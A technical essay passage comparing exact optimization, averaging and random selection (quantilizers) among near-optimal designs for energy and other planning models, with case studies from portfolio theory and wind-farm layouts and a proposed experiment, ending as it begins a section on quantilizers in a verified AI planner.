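To use hit-and-run on a few total capacities, a planner first needs the boundary of the near-optimal set in terms of those capacities. A program has to find this boundary by solving the model many times, because nobody can read it directly from a model with millions of variables.

Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, approximate the boundary of the near-optimal set from inside and outside. Their method keeps an inner region, made of designs it has already found and their averages, and an outer region, bounded by limits that no near-optimal design can exceed. In each round it takes the point of the outer region farthest from the inner one and solves the model for the near-optimal design nearest that point. That design enlarges the inner region. If the point was not near-optimal, the method adds a limit that excludes it from the outer region. The distance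 between the two regions is the largest possible error, so the program can stop when that distance is small enough.

They tested this on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with a slack of 10% and six kinds of power plant. The largest error fell to 1 GW after 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW after 144. None of the five older methods could guarantee an error of at most 1 GW after 200 rounds. One of them, which starts by minimizing and maximizing each capacity, missed a design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas power. The closest design it found used a lot of wind and no solar power, so a reader of its results might have concluded that the moderate mix was too expensive.

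Finding the farthest point becomes slow as the inner region gains designs. Hajikazemi and Steinke proved that this point is always a corner of the outer region, so a program can list the corners and compare them. On a European model, their search took at most 7 seconds per round, while the original search took more than 8 hours in round 94. Solving the energy model twice per round takes nearly all the remaining time.

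Funke and colleagues changed the solver instead. Their method, Funplex, saves the near-optimal designs that other methods discard as simplex moves toward an optimum. It also starts each new search where a similar one ended.

| Source | Model | Capacities | Slack | Largest possible error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funke and colleagues | Local energy hub, 450 variables | 4 | 5% | Unknown | 19 seconds |
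| Turan and colleagues | Switzerland, one region | 6 | 10% | 0.1 GW | 4 hours 26 minutes |
| Hajikazemi and Steinke | Europe, 2.72 million variables | 8 | 5% | 4% of each capacity's range | About 27 hours |

The 27 hours are estimated from median solving times of 232 and 159 seconds over 247 rounds. Funplex took 19 seconds, compared with 125 for random directions and 155 for another established method, all using the same home-made solver. Its advantage over commercial software may be smaller, since Gurobi solves this model in 0.2 seconds and could run all 200 searches in about 40 seconds. Funplex also becomes numerically unstable above 1,000 variables, so it can't yet handle a national model.

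An error of 4% amounts to 44 GW for solar panels with fixed mountings, whose capacity can lie anywhere between 184 and 1,290 GW. It can also distort an even draw, because much of the volume of a high-dimensional set lies near its boundary. If the set were an eight-dimensional box and the program missed 4% of its width on every side, it would miss 49% of the volume. The Swiss map is much tighter, with an inner region that has 98% of the volume of the outer one.

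Once the map exists, drawing eight capacities takes almost no time, but to rank the draws by modelled cost, the planner has to solve the model for each one. Averaging the costs of the corners is no substitute, because if the corners use the whole slack, their average will too, even if the draw itself is cheaper. At 159 seconds each, solving the model for 1,000 draws from the European set would take 44 hours. By the volume rule for eight dimensions, picking one of the cheapest 100 would lower the average excess cost from 4.4% to 3.3%. Those 100 designs fall within a slack of about 3.75%, so the planner could get practically the same distribution in less time by mapping the set again with that slack and drawing once.

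## Deterministic alternatives to a random draw

Random selection is one way to stop a design's tiny lead in the model from deciding what people build. Several other methods also do this and return the same design every time. Each requires some knowledge of the model's errors and fails when that knowledge is wrong.

### Robust optimization and uncertainty penalties

In robust optimization, the modeller states a range for each uncertain number, and the program finds the design that does best when every number takes its worst value in that range. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, traces the idea to Soyster in 1973. Suppose a design must respect the limit $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$, and each $a_j$ may be wrong by up to $\delta_j$. The robust version of the limit is

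$$\sum_j \left(a_j x_j + \delta_j |x_j|\right) \le b,$$

which still fits into a linear program.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested the method on 90 linear programs from the NETLIB collection. They describe the tests further in *Robust optimization* (2002). They treated coefficients such as −8.598819 as uncertain, because these probably describe a technical process, and treated simple ones as exact. When they randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%, the original optimal solution broke at least one limit by more than half of the limit's value in 13 of the 90 programs.

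For example, one limit in a program called PILOT4 requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. The worst combination of 0.01% changes leaves the sum short by about 105, or 450% of the required amount. This is possible only because the optimal solution meets the limit with terms that have a combined size of about a million and nearly cancel out.

Robust solutions that could withstand errors of up to 0.1% never had an objective more than 1% worse than the optimum, so a slack of 1% was enough to include solutions far more reliable than the optimum. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found the same with a truss, a frame of thin bars. Under a stray load 1% as large as the intended one, the optimal truss had 17 times the compliance, a measure of how much it gives way. A robust truss avoided this weakness, and its compliance under the intended load was only 0.24% higher than the optimal truss's.

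But a range can protect only against errors in numbers that the model contains, not against a cost that the modeller forgot. Ranges also do little to help with a near-tie. If technology A costs €50 per kilowatt (kW) a year, B costs €49.99, and either price may be up to €10 too low, the robust prices are €60 and €59.99, and the program still builds only B.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's second version assumes that independent errors rarely all go the wrong way at once. Applied to the cost, it minimizes

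$$\sum_j c_j x_j + \Omega \sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 x_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the error in price $c_j$. The second term is a penalty for uncertain predictions. It favours designs that spread their investment, because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors are normal, a penalty of $\Omega$ = 5.24 standard deviations keeps the chance of a higher cost to about one in a million. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that this works only with strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and have light tails.

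A planner can also apply such a penalty to whole designs. In the earlier choice between a proven design and one with a new kind of storage, any penalty above 0.6 standard deviations favours the proven design, as shrinkage did. The two methods differ on designs that look expensive and have noisy estimates, because shrinkage lowers those estimates towards the average and a penalty raises them further. A penalty also doesn't correct for errors that nobody suspects. If a line missing from the input file makes a design look too cheap, its stated uncertainty may still be very small.

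### Prices that rise with capacity

Penny switching happens because the last unit of each technology costs the same as the first. In *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimisation Models*, the price instead rises in a straight line from the low end of its estimated range to the high end as capacity grows. The cost of building $x$ is then quadratic:

$$K(x) = c_{\text{low}}\,x + \frac{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}{2\,x_{\max}}\,x^2,$$

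where $x_{\max}$ is the most that the model may build. The program starts with the cheapest units of every technology and stops expanding one when the next unit of another is cheaper.

In a model of Germany's energy system in 2050, the linear version's solution included 57 gigawatts (GW) of offshore wind. Making offshore turbines 5% cheaper raised this to 75 GW, the most the model allowed, and making them 10% more expensive reduced it to zero. In the quadratic version, which used rising prices, a 10% change in turbine cost in either direction moved the capacity by only about 3.7 GW. This version took about twice as long to solve.

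Some of this stability comes from the modeller's choice of curve, because a wider price range or a lower capacity limit makes the curve steeper and the mix more even. The range reflects differences between real projects, such as 80 wind turbines that cost between €857 and €1,613 per kW. Those differences justify a rising price if developers use the best sites first, but they poorly represent a forecast error that affects all turbines, which would shift the whole curve up or down. In some cases the price should fall because manufacturers learn as they build more, but the usual solvers cannot handle a falling curve directly.

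The method also understates costs, because every technology starts at the low end of its cost range and reaches its average price only at full capacity. As with the barrier method, listing the same turbine twice increases its share, because both entries start with cheap units.

### Central points

Another option is to choose a design from the middle of the near-optimal set, which the barrier method sometimes does by accident. Grochowicz, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2022), in *Intersecting near-optimal spaces*, did this deliberately for the European power system. They mapped the near-optimal set for each of 41 weather years in terms of total spending on solar power, onshore wind, offshore wind, gas turbines and new transmission. Then they kept only the combinations that belonged to all 41 sets and took the Chebyshev centre of that region, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside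 it.

Any change in the five totals smaller than the ball's radius leaves the design near-optimal in every year. Grochowicz and colleagues translated the totals back into full designs and simulated four decades of operation to confirm that they worked. These designs had more onshore wind and solar power than the cheapest design and emitted less than half as much carbon dioxide.

The centre can also be cheaper than an even draw. In the pyramid from the previous section, with five options each measured by its extra cost, the Chebyshev centre uses 69% of the slack, while an even draw uses 83% on average. But unlike an even draw, the centre depends on the units, because measuring solar panels in square metres instead of euros changes the shape of the ball.

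A central design is far from the limits in the model, but it may be close to a real limit that the model omits. Grochowicz and colleagues describe their kind of robustness as geometric and only loosely connected to robust optimization. If every near-optimal design includes coal plants because the model omits a cost, the central design includes them too.

### Averaging many perturbed runs

Investors have the same trouble with exact optimization. Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s, finds the mix of shares with the highest expected return for a given risk, but small errors in the estimated returns can lead to extreme portfolios. *Estimation Error and Portfolio Optimization* (Michaud and Michaud, 2007) describes a remedy called resampling. A program repeatedly draws a new set of estimates from the range that the data allow and finds the optimal portfolio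 for each set. It then averages the portfolios.

They illustrate it with 20 large American companies and ten years of monthly returns. For an investor who cares only about return, the standard method puts all the money into one company. Resampling gives each company a weight equal to the probability that it really has the highest return.

Michaud and Michaud measured the benefit by simulating markets in which they knew the true returns. On average, the resampled portfolios had less risk than the standard ones and about the same return. They also cite a study by Markowitz and Usmen, who gave the standard method better estimates from Bayesian statistics and still found resampling superior in all 30 tests. Harvey and colleagues disputed this result, and Michaud and Michaud reply that Harvey's group computed the portfolios differently. Michaud and Michaud have a financial interest in the answer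 because they hold patents on the method and sell it. They acknowledge that resampling doesn't improve portfolios that lack constraints such as a ban on negative holdings.

An energy planner could repeatedly perturb the prices, solve the model and average the resulting designs. In a simple choice between the IIASA model's two reactor types, with independent price errors, the average would have 56% breeders, because breeders were cheaper in 56% of cases. This resampling also treats duplicate entries correctly if both copies of a turbine get the same error in each run. It needs realistic error distributions, including the correlations between errors, and it cannot remove an error present in every run.

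### A second criterion

Planners can also choose among near-tied designs on other grounds. Neumann and Brown suggest that policymakers can take account of public opposition to power lines and onshore turbines, or of an uneven distribution of new infrastructure, without making the system much more expensive. Lombardi et al. mention proposals to minimize carbon emissions as a second objective in *What is redundant and what is not* (2023).

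Choosing by a criterion works better than a random draw when the criterion captures the harm missing from the model. In the river-water example, a planner who minimizes water use within a small slack avoids all the hidden harm, whereas a random draw from all the designs avoids half of it on average.

The planner has to know which harm to look for, though, and the method creates a second exact optimizer. This optimizer will use all the slack for even a tiny improvement in the second criterion, and it can exploit errors in that criterion as the first did with errors in the prices. Setting a limit, such as a maximum amount of water, reduces this risk because using less than the limit brings no further gain.

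The next table applies all these methods to a design that needs 100 kW from technologies A and B. A costs €50 per kW a year. B costs either €49.99, a near-tie, or €45, a clear lead. For methods that need an error distribution, the two prices have independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of €5.

| Method | kW of B at €49.99 | kW of B at €45 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimizer | 100 | 100 |
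| Robust optimization, both prices up to €10 higher | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty of two standard deviations | 50 | 69 |
| Prices rising from €10 below the estimate to €10 above it | 50 | 62.5 |
| Centre of the near-optimal set, slack of 5% | 50 | 77.5 |
| Average of many perturbed runs | 50 | 76 |
| Second criterion that favours A, slack of 5% | 0 | 55 |

### Why a mix often beats a draw

Four of these methods split a near-tie evenly, which is often better than tossing a coin between A and B. Suppose design A takes 10 million cubic metres of water a year from one river, and design B takes the same amount from another. The damage to each river grows with the square of the amount taken, so taking 10 million does €100 million of damage and taking 5 million does €25 million. A coin toss always leads to €100 million of damage, whereas taking half from each river does €50 million in total.

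This is the strongest argument against dice. Real cost is convex if a mix of two designs never costs more than the average of the two. For any random choice of a design $x$, it then follows that

$$R(E[x]) \;\le\; E[R(x)],$$

so the average design costs no more than the draw does on average. The planner does not have to know the real cost $R$, only that it is convex. In a linear program, the average design is also feasible, and its modelled cost is no higher than that of the draw.

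The mix even keeps the quantilizer's guarantee. If the hidden harm $h$ is convex and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution,

$$h(E_Q[x]) \;\le\; E_Q[h(x)] \;\le\; \frac{E_\gamma[h]}{q}.$$

In the earlier example of one false bargain among 10,000 designs, a random draw from the cheapest 1,000 can still lose the full €30 billion. The average of those 1,000 designs gives the bad one a weight of one thousandth, so it loses at most €30 million if costs are convex. This makes the average a much better choice for a system that people build only once.

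The argument compares the mix only with the draw. Either may still cost more than the exact optimizer's design.

### Where the middle is the wrong choice

Many projects are indivisible. If a power line can pass a lake on the west or the east side, the average route goes through the water. Fixed costs can also make a mix more expensive than either design alone. Suppose two designs for offshore wind each need a new €1 billion port, in different places. Choosing one design by coin toss means spending €1 billion on a port, but a mix needs both ports and so €2 billion.

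Omitted harms can also make a compromise between two designs worse than either one, even when the modelled cost is linear. Suppose the first turbines in an unspoilt valley do most of the damage to the landscape, so that ten turbines do €80 million of harm and twenty do €100 million. Putting all twenty in either of two such valleys does €100 million of harm, while putting ten in each does €160 million. A model that omits landscape harm would not show this difference.

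Large systems are closer to convex than small ones. An average of 20.5 nuclear plants across a continent is easy to round, but half a plant in a single region is useless. Averaging therefore seems better suited to total capacities than to sites, routes and single large projects.

### When a random choice is strictly better

Suppose a planner must build A or B and cannot mix them. The model contains one of two errors, and nobody knows how likely each is. The table gives the loss in billions of euros:

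| | Error 1 | Error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Build A | 10 | 0 |
| Build B | 0 | 10 |
| Even draw, on average | 5 | 5 |

Each fixed choice can lose 10. If the planner builds A with probability $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ under the first error and $10(1-p)$ under the second. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where the expected loss is 5 under either error.

The random draw works only if the error cannot depend on the result. If an opponent could cause the first error after seeing the planner draw A, the loss would be 10 again. The planner also has to judge success by expected value, because the actual loss is still either 10 or nothing. If the planner could combine half of A with half of B, and each half lost half as much as the full design, the mix would lose 5 for certain without a random draw.

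Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, worked out the general conditions under which a random choice cannot improve on the best fixed one. They study risk measures, which are rules that turn an uncertain outcome into a single number. When the probabilities are known, randomizing cannot help if the risk measure and the set of options are both convex. It also cannot help, for any set of options, if the measure never rates a lottery between two outcomes as better than both. Most common measures meet this second condition, including expected cost, expected utility and variance-based risk.

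A few measures can score a lottery above the best single choice. In one example, a manager must choose one of five projects and scores each choice by its expected profit minus a penalty for results below the average. The best single project scores 0.53, but a lottery that picks project 1 with 81% probability and project 4 with 19% scores 0.69. The higher score seems to reflect the odd measure more than the value of lotteries.

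A random choice can be better, however, when the probabilities are unknown and the planner judges each choice by the worst distribution in some set. Delage and colleagues proved that, for every risk measure of this kind that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem with non-convex options in which a random choice is strictly better than any fixed one. In the project example with uncertain probabilities, the best fixed choice guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million, while a lottery over three projects guarantees $1.48 million.

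The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. Delage and colleagues list several that might benefit, including where to put facilities and which power plants to run, and leave it to future work to find out whether they do.

They also note that once the manager knows the result of the draw, the best single project may look better than the one drawn, which tempts the manager to ignore the draw. A contract with a penalty, a third party who carries out the decision or a public announcement can prevent this. The problem is serious for infrastructure because years pass between the draw and the end of construction, and the losing side has a strong reason to demand another draw.

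Newer work has found gains from randomizing in more specific problems. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) considers a planner who blocks links in a network to limit the flow through it. On new data, the random strategies always had lower risk than the fixed ones. But the comparison includes only cases where randomizing had already helped by at least 1% on the original data, and the advantage disappears as the probabilities become known with certainty. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) describes related results for setting prices and choosing which products to offer. Shops can change such decisions often, so their losses average out over many draws, but planners of a national power grid can't repeat their decisions this way.

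According to *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018), the best random strategy can also be easier to find than the fixed choice with the best worst case, which is hard to find even in simple settings.

### The Bayesian objection

A planner with one settled probability distribution over the errors never needs a random draw, and on this view a planner who wants one has not finished thinking about the probabilities. As with shrinkage, the draw's expected loss is an average over designs, so it cannot be lower than that of the best one. If the planner in the last table believes that the first error has a probability of 60%, building A loses 6 on average, building B loses 4 and an even draw loses 5. At exactly 50% all three lose 5, so the draw neither helps nor harms.

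The usual reply is that the distribution has errors of its own. People who forgot a cost when they built the model will probably forget it again when they estimate the model's uncertainty. If they treat all errors as independent normal noise of equal size, they will choose the design with the lowest modelled cost, so they will always build the one that looks cheapest only because the model omits that cost. The quantilizer's limit on harm depends on γ, not on that distribution.

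A Bayesian can answer by including the chance of an unknown error. Someone who suspects that one of the cheapest designs only looks cheap because of such an error could skip those designs and always build the 500th cheapest. If the errors are unrelated to that rank, this fixed rule is about as safe as a random draw from the best 1,000. In principle, then, a careful enough reasoner can always find a fixed rule that does as well as a random draw.

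Unlike a fixed rule, a random draw doesn't require the planner to assume anything about where in the ranking the errors are. This matters most when other people have an interest in the outcome. A supplier who knew that the planner always took the 500th design could adjust a flawed proposal until it landed there. With a draw from 1,000 designs, a single proposal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, wherever it ranks. Delage and colleagues mention that the nobles of Renaissance Venice used the same protection, choosing their head of state partly by lot so that no faction could easily impose its will.

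## Tests of selected designs outside the model that selected them

Whether exact or random selection does better depends on the size and pattern of a model's errors, which planners rarely know. They can learn about these errors by scoring a chosen design with data or a model that wasn't used to choose it. Investors have done this for decades because they can eventually observe how each portfolio performed. Engineers can seldom wait to see how a design performs in practice, so they usually test it in a second model.

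### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, planners select designs in one model and evaluate them in another. If they use the same data for both, an error that made a design look cheap during selection also makes it look cheap in the test. They also need to give every selection rule the same list of designs and the same test conditions.

The test should report both average and worst outcomes. *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future* (2025) measures regret, which is a design's cost in a scenario minus the lowest possible cost in that scenario. Average regret ranks designs in the same order as average cost, because the amount subtracted in each scenario is the same for every design. Worst-case regret and worst-case cost can rank designs differently. Suppose the lowest possible cost is €100 billion in one scenario and €150 billion in another. Design A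 costs €110 billion and €151 billion, and design B costs €101 billion and €155 billion. A has the lower worst-case cost, but B has the lower worst-case regret (€5 billion instead of €10 billion) and the lower average cost.

Comparing designs on cost alone can miss blackouts. *Assessing Modeling Fidelity for Long-Term Battery Energy Storage Planning* (2026) points out that the hour when demand most exceeds wind and solar output may not fall on the day with the largest sustained shortage. A model with simplified time steps can therefore match the year's totals and still omit the sequence of hours that would empty the batteries.

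A test that measures only how much a result changes can also mislead. In *Robust design of bicycle infrastructure networks* (2025), random noise in the demand data slightly improved the networks, on average, from every planning method except the one that was already nearly optimal. That method appeared less robust, mainly because it had little room to improve.

### Optimized portfolios and equal weights

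The longest-running debate about such tests began with *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (Michaud, 1989). Michaud argued that mean-variance optimizers tend to maximize the effects of errors in their inputs, because they put the most money into the shares whose returns the investor has overestimated. Without constraints, they can do worse than putting the same amount into every share. Michaud still rated optimization above many ad hoc methods and recommended better inputs and sensible constraints.

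Mark Kritzman replied in 2006 that this charge was hype. A later book chapter, *Error Maximization*, makes the same case. When assets have similar returns and risks, small errors can badly distort the weights, but the resulting portfolio performs almost like the correct one.

This is the flat-landscape argument applied to shares. If wrong weights hardly matter, choosing them by exact optimization does little harm, and the same is true of drawing one of the near-tied portfolios at random. The argument holds only if the assets are close substitutes in reality, not just in the estimates.

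In Michaud (2019), *Comment on* Kritzman's paper, Michaud tested Kritzman's own example of eight country indices with nearly identical returns. Michaud treated Kritzman's figures as the truth, simulated 60 months of returns from them, optimized on the simulated data and scored the result with the true figures. The scores below are utilities, which reward return and penalize risk:

| Risk aversion | Best possible portfolio | Equal weights | Optimized portfolio, on average |
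|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

At low risk aversion, equal weights come within 0.1 of the best score, so scores change little among portfolios close to equal weights. The optimizer's portfolios are far enough from equal weights to score worse. Their loss grows from 1.2 to 2.9 as risk aversion rises, which suggests that much of it comes from the extra risk of putting too much money into a few countries. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different assets, the optimized portfolio scored about the same as equal weights. Michaud sells a rival method, resampling. *When Michaud Optimization Fails* found that resampling lost to standard optimization in about 30% of cases.

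DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 portfolio optimization models on seven sets of real market data and found that none was consistently better than giving every asset equal weight. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimization method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal weights.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010, *In Defense of Optimization*) blamed the poor results of optimized portfolios in tests of this kind on the return forecasts. These tests usually estimate future returns from a short, moving window of past data, which often produces implausible forecasts. They found that optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights when the forecasts came from longer samples, even without any special knowledge of the market.

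Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the 2009 comparison with data up to 2023. They re-optimized every month using the previous 120 months of data and subtracted trading costs. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's return above a riskless investment by its standard deviation. The first column of results shows the optimum with hindsight, and the third shows results without short selling (negative holdings).

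| Assets | Optimum with hindsight | Optimized | Optimized, no short selling | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Three US market factors | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 21 US portfolios | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 24 US portfolios | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

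Plain optimization lost to equal weights on four of the six datasets, and only its win on the last dataset was statistically significant. With short selling banned, it won on five, but only two of those wins were significant even at the 10% level. The ban improved results on datasets where plain optimization did badly but worsened them where it did well. More strategies beat equal weights than in 2009, but none did so on every dataset.

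Equal weighting averages the options, so this record supports averaging more than it supports random choice. For eight shares with equal and independent risks, an equal-weight portfolio has one eighth the variance of a single share. A portfolio drawn uniformly at random from all possible splits has, on average, two ninths the variance of a single share, which is 78% higher than the equal-weight portfolio's.

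### Wind-farm layouts scored in other models

Wind turbines leave a wake of slower air behind them, so their positions affect how much energy a farm produces. As part of the International Energy Agency's Wind Task 37, Baker, Stanley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Practices for Wake Model and Optimization Algorithm Selection*, asked researchers to find the best layouts for a set of test farms. In one test, five participants placed nine turbines using any wake model and any search method. Each participant then scored all five layouts in their own wake model. The table shows how far each layout's yearly energy fell short of the best layout in the same model:

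| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 0.6% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Layout 2 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| Layout 3 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Layout 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.07% | 0 | 0.03% |
| Layout 5 | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0 | 0.05% | 0 |

Only participants 4 and 5 had found the best layout under their own models. Participant 2's layout ranked last even in model 2. Three of the five searches had stopped at a local optimum, a layout that no small change improves, so the losses reflect poor searching as well as differences between the models.

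The scores also allow a small test of selection. Suppose that one model picks from the five layouts and the other four models judge the choice. Over all five possible selecting models, the results are:

| Rule | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best layout | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Even draw from the best two | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Even draw from the best three | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Even draw from all five | 1.7% | 7.1% |

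Exact selection does at least as well as every draw, because layouts 4 and 5 are the top two in all five models. The draw from the best two loses nothing because those layouts are nearly identical. This is weak evidence, since there are only five layouts, two of the participants used versions of the same wake model, and the comparison would not reveal an error common to all the models.

In another test, all participants used the same wake model but different search methods. The best of ten layouts produced 7.9% more energy than the worst with 16 turbines, and 13.5% more with 64. These gaps are too large for the layouts to count as near-ties, so a planner with a poor search method can gain more from improving the search than from a better rule for choosing among near-ties.

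In *Validation of RANS-calibrated engineering models and ANN-based surrogate*, Schøler, Simutis and colleagues (2026) optimized layouts in ten versions of fast wake models and re-scored the best layout from each with a detailed airflow simulation. Each simulation takes about 30 hours on 1,000 processor cores.

The ten layouts produced between 3,080 and 3,093 gigawatt-hours a year, a spread of 0.4%. Each layout's fast model had underestimated its output, by 1% to 11%, so the expected disappointment did not appear. A model that was 11% too low still found a layout within 0.1% of the best. Most of its error must have been common to all layouts, so it did not affect the choice. A random pick from the ten would have produced 0.14% less than the best on average.

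A neural network predicted the airflow best, but its layout had the lowest output of the ten. Schøler and colleagues suspect that detailed wake models create more local optima in which a search can get stuck, though their check gave only slight support for this. They also had to use wind directions one degree apart during optimization, because with coarser steps the search would have exploited false gaps between the modeled wakes.

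O'Neill, Réthoré and colleagues (2025), in *Wind Farm Layout Optimization Accounting for Uncertainty in Model Selection*, found small gains from planning for several wake models at once. In the best case, this reduced the uncertainty in wake losses by 0.26% but raised the losses themselves by 0.13%.

### Energy designs under other weather, costs and physics

Energy planners often optimize for a single weather year. *Robust Capacity Expansion Modelling for Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) tested such designs for Germany against other weather years and changed them wherever supply fell short. Preventing all shortages over 40 years raised the annual cost by 1.6% to 2.9%. Wind and solar capacity can vary substantially among designs whose costs are within about that much of the minimum.

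Coarse time steps hide shortages too. *A Dynamic Strategic Plan for Transition to Campus-Scale Clean Electricity* (2025) planned a university's energy supply with monthly, weekly and daily steps, then ran each plan at two-hour resolution. Plans made with coarser steps had lower modelled costs but left more demand unmet in the two-hour runs. They also had fewer wind turbines, because averaging over long steps hides the hours when wind power makes up for missing sunlight.

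Simplified physics can change a design while barely changing its modelled cost. *Time to AC-t* (2026) planned the Texas power system with two simple descriptions of the grid and a more realistic one. The total costs agreed within 0.25%, but the plans from the simple versions had 38% to 55% less storage. Each plan was costed in its own model, so the similar totals do not mean that the low-storage plans would work almost as well on a realistic grid.

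The largest losses, up to 30.9%, came from price changes in the industrial energy system that Schricker and colleagues planned. They also mapped all the plans that stay below a chosen regret in every scenario. With regret limited to 3.5%, the possible range for each capacity was about 60% as wide as with a 10% limit. A planner could draw any plan from that set and lose at most 3.5% in the scenarios considered, but only because the planner has already checked every scenario.

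A design optimized for one year of weather can also rank only slightly better than average when tested over many years. *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026) planned small power systems for remote African communities using one year of weather and demand, then simulated the candidates over the same 500 artificial years. The original choice ranked 87th of 201 on criteria that included the risk of high costs and unmet demand, while a random candidate would rank 101st on average. The best design had 31% more solar panels than the original choice, which saved diesel in years with little sun. The ranks do not show how much worse the original choice was, and the criteria changed along with the weather.

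Designs that guard against bad outcomes do not always perform better in tests. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) compared a fleet sized for average conditions in past data with two more cautious fleets. In three test periods, both cautious fleets cost more, and the one designed to limit high total cost did worse than the one designed to limit regret. In another period, the differences were too small to rank the fleets.

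The closest thing to a test of exact against random selection is in Crozier's *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025). Grid operators can lower costs by switching off some power lines. They often choose which lines in a simplified "DC" model that treats voltage as constant, then check the choice in a more accurate "AC" model, where power plants can still adjust their output but the switches stay fixed. In the 13 networks Crozier studied, the optimal DC choice left no workable way to run the grid.

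Crozier searched for other switching plans within a set cost margin and found a workable one for each of the 13 networks. Some runs gave the lines random weights, and the number and quality of the plans found depended heavily on the search method. Crozier chose these networks because the exact method fails on them, so they do not show how often it fails in general. Crozier also used the AC model to make the final selection, whereas a quantilizer draws one design without using a second model to screen it.

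### An experiment that would compare the two rules

There seems to be no published comparison of exact and quantilized selection on an infrastructure model. The European models described earlier are fast enough for one. These settings would suffice:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Selection model | Europe in 34 regions, one weather year, simplified grid |
| Base distribution γ | 1,000 complete designs, made from engineers' proposals with random variations |
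| Exact rules | Cheapest design in the whole model; cheapest of the 1,000 |
| Quantilizers | $q$ = 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% |
| Other rules | Even draw from all 1,000; average of the cheapest 100 |
| Prices | 50 sets, each used once for selection and otherwise for testing |
| Test model | Hourly steps, a more detailed grid and ten other weather years |

The experiment needs both exact rules because an optimizer that searches the whole model can find designs that γ does not contain. Choosing the cheapest of the 1,000 shows the effect of the rule alone. The average of the cheapest 100 shows whether any advantage of the draw comes from randomness or from avoiding an extreme design. A second run could take γ from the near-optimal set, but exploring that set takes several hundred solves, according to *A Parallelized Cutting-Plane Algorithm for Computationally Efficient Modelling to Generate Alternatives*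 (2025).

The quantilizer can be tested without random draws. With 1,000 designs and $q$ = 10%, its average result is the average over the cheapest 100, and its chance of a bad outcome is the share of those 100 that turn out badly. Testing all 1,000 designs in ten weather years takes 10,000 runs. If each run takes 159 seconds, the median time for one solve of Hajikazemi and Steinke's European model, the full test takes 18 days on one machine or about a day on twenty. A finer test model would take longer. New construction prices take almost no computing time to test, because they do not change how a finished system operates.

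*Resilience metrics to guide back-up investments in the power system* (2025) prices unmet demand at €100,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, failing to supply 0.001% of Europe's yearly electricity would cost about €3.6 billion, or 1.5% of the cost of a €246 billion system. This could outweigh every other difference between the rules, so the experiment should also report shortages separately.

With ordinary price errors alone, theory predicts that the exact optimizer's designs will cost less on average, at least if the errors are equally large for all designs. The experiment should therefore include errors planted in the selection model but not in the test model. One version would make about five of the 1,000 designs look cheaper than they are, and another would omit a cost that rises steadily as the modelled cost falls. A separate team should choose the errors and keep them secret, since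 anyone who knows the selection rules could plant errors that favour one rule.

The results would give a break-even probability for the rare error. Suppose the draw at $q$ = 10% costs 0.5% more than the exact optimizer when the model has no such error, and a false bargain really costs 30% more. Suppose also that when the model does contain the error, the optimizer always picks a false bargain and the draw picks one 5% of the time. The draw then has the lower expected cost if the chance of such an error is above about 1.8%.

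The researchers should fix $q$ at 10% for the main comparison in advance, so that neither side can choose its best setting afterwards. The result would count against the exact optimizer if the draw cost at most 0.5% more without planted errors and had a break-even probability below 2%. It would count against the quantilizer if the draw cost over 2% more without planted errors, or if the average of the cheapest 100 designs did at least as well as the draw both on average and in the worst 5% of outcomes. Lower disappointment should count for neither side, because a planner can also reduce disappointment by correcting the forecast. For results in between, the better rule depends on how often planning models contain errors like the planted ones, which an audit of published models could estimate.

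## Random selection in an AI planner with a verifier

When many plans pass the verifier in the guaranteed-safe AI framework, a quantilizer can choose among them. Suppose an AI planner draws 10,000 power-system designs from a base distribution γ. The specification limits the chance of a blackout in the weather that the world model includes, and the verifier proves that 2,000 of the designs meet it. The quantilizer ranks these by modelled cost, keeps the cheapest 200 and picks one at random.

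### What the proof covers and what the draw covers

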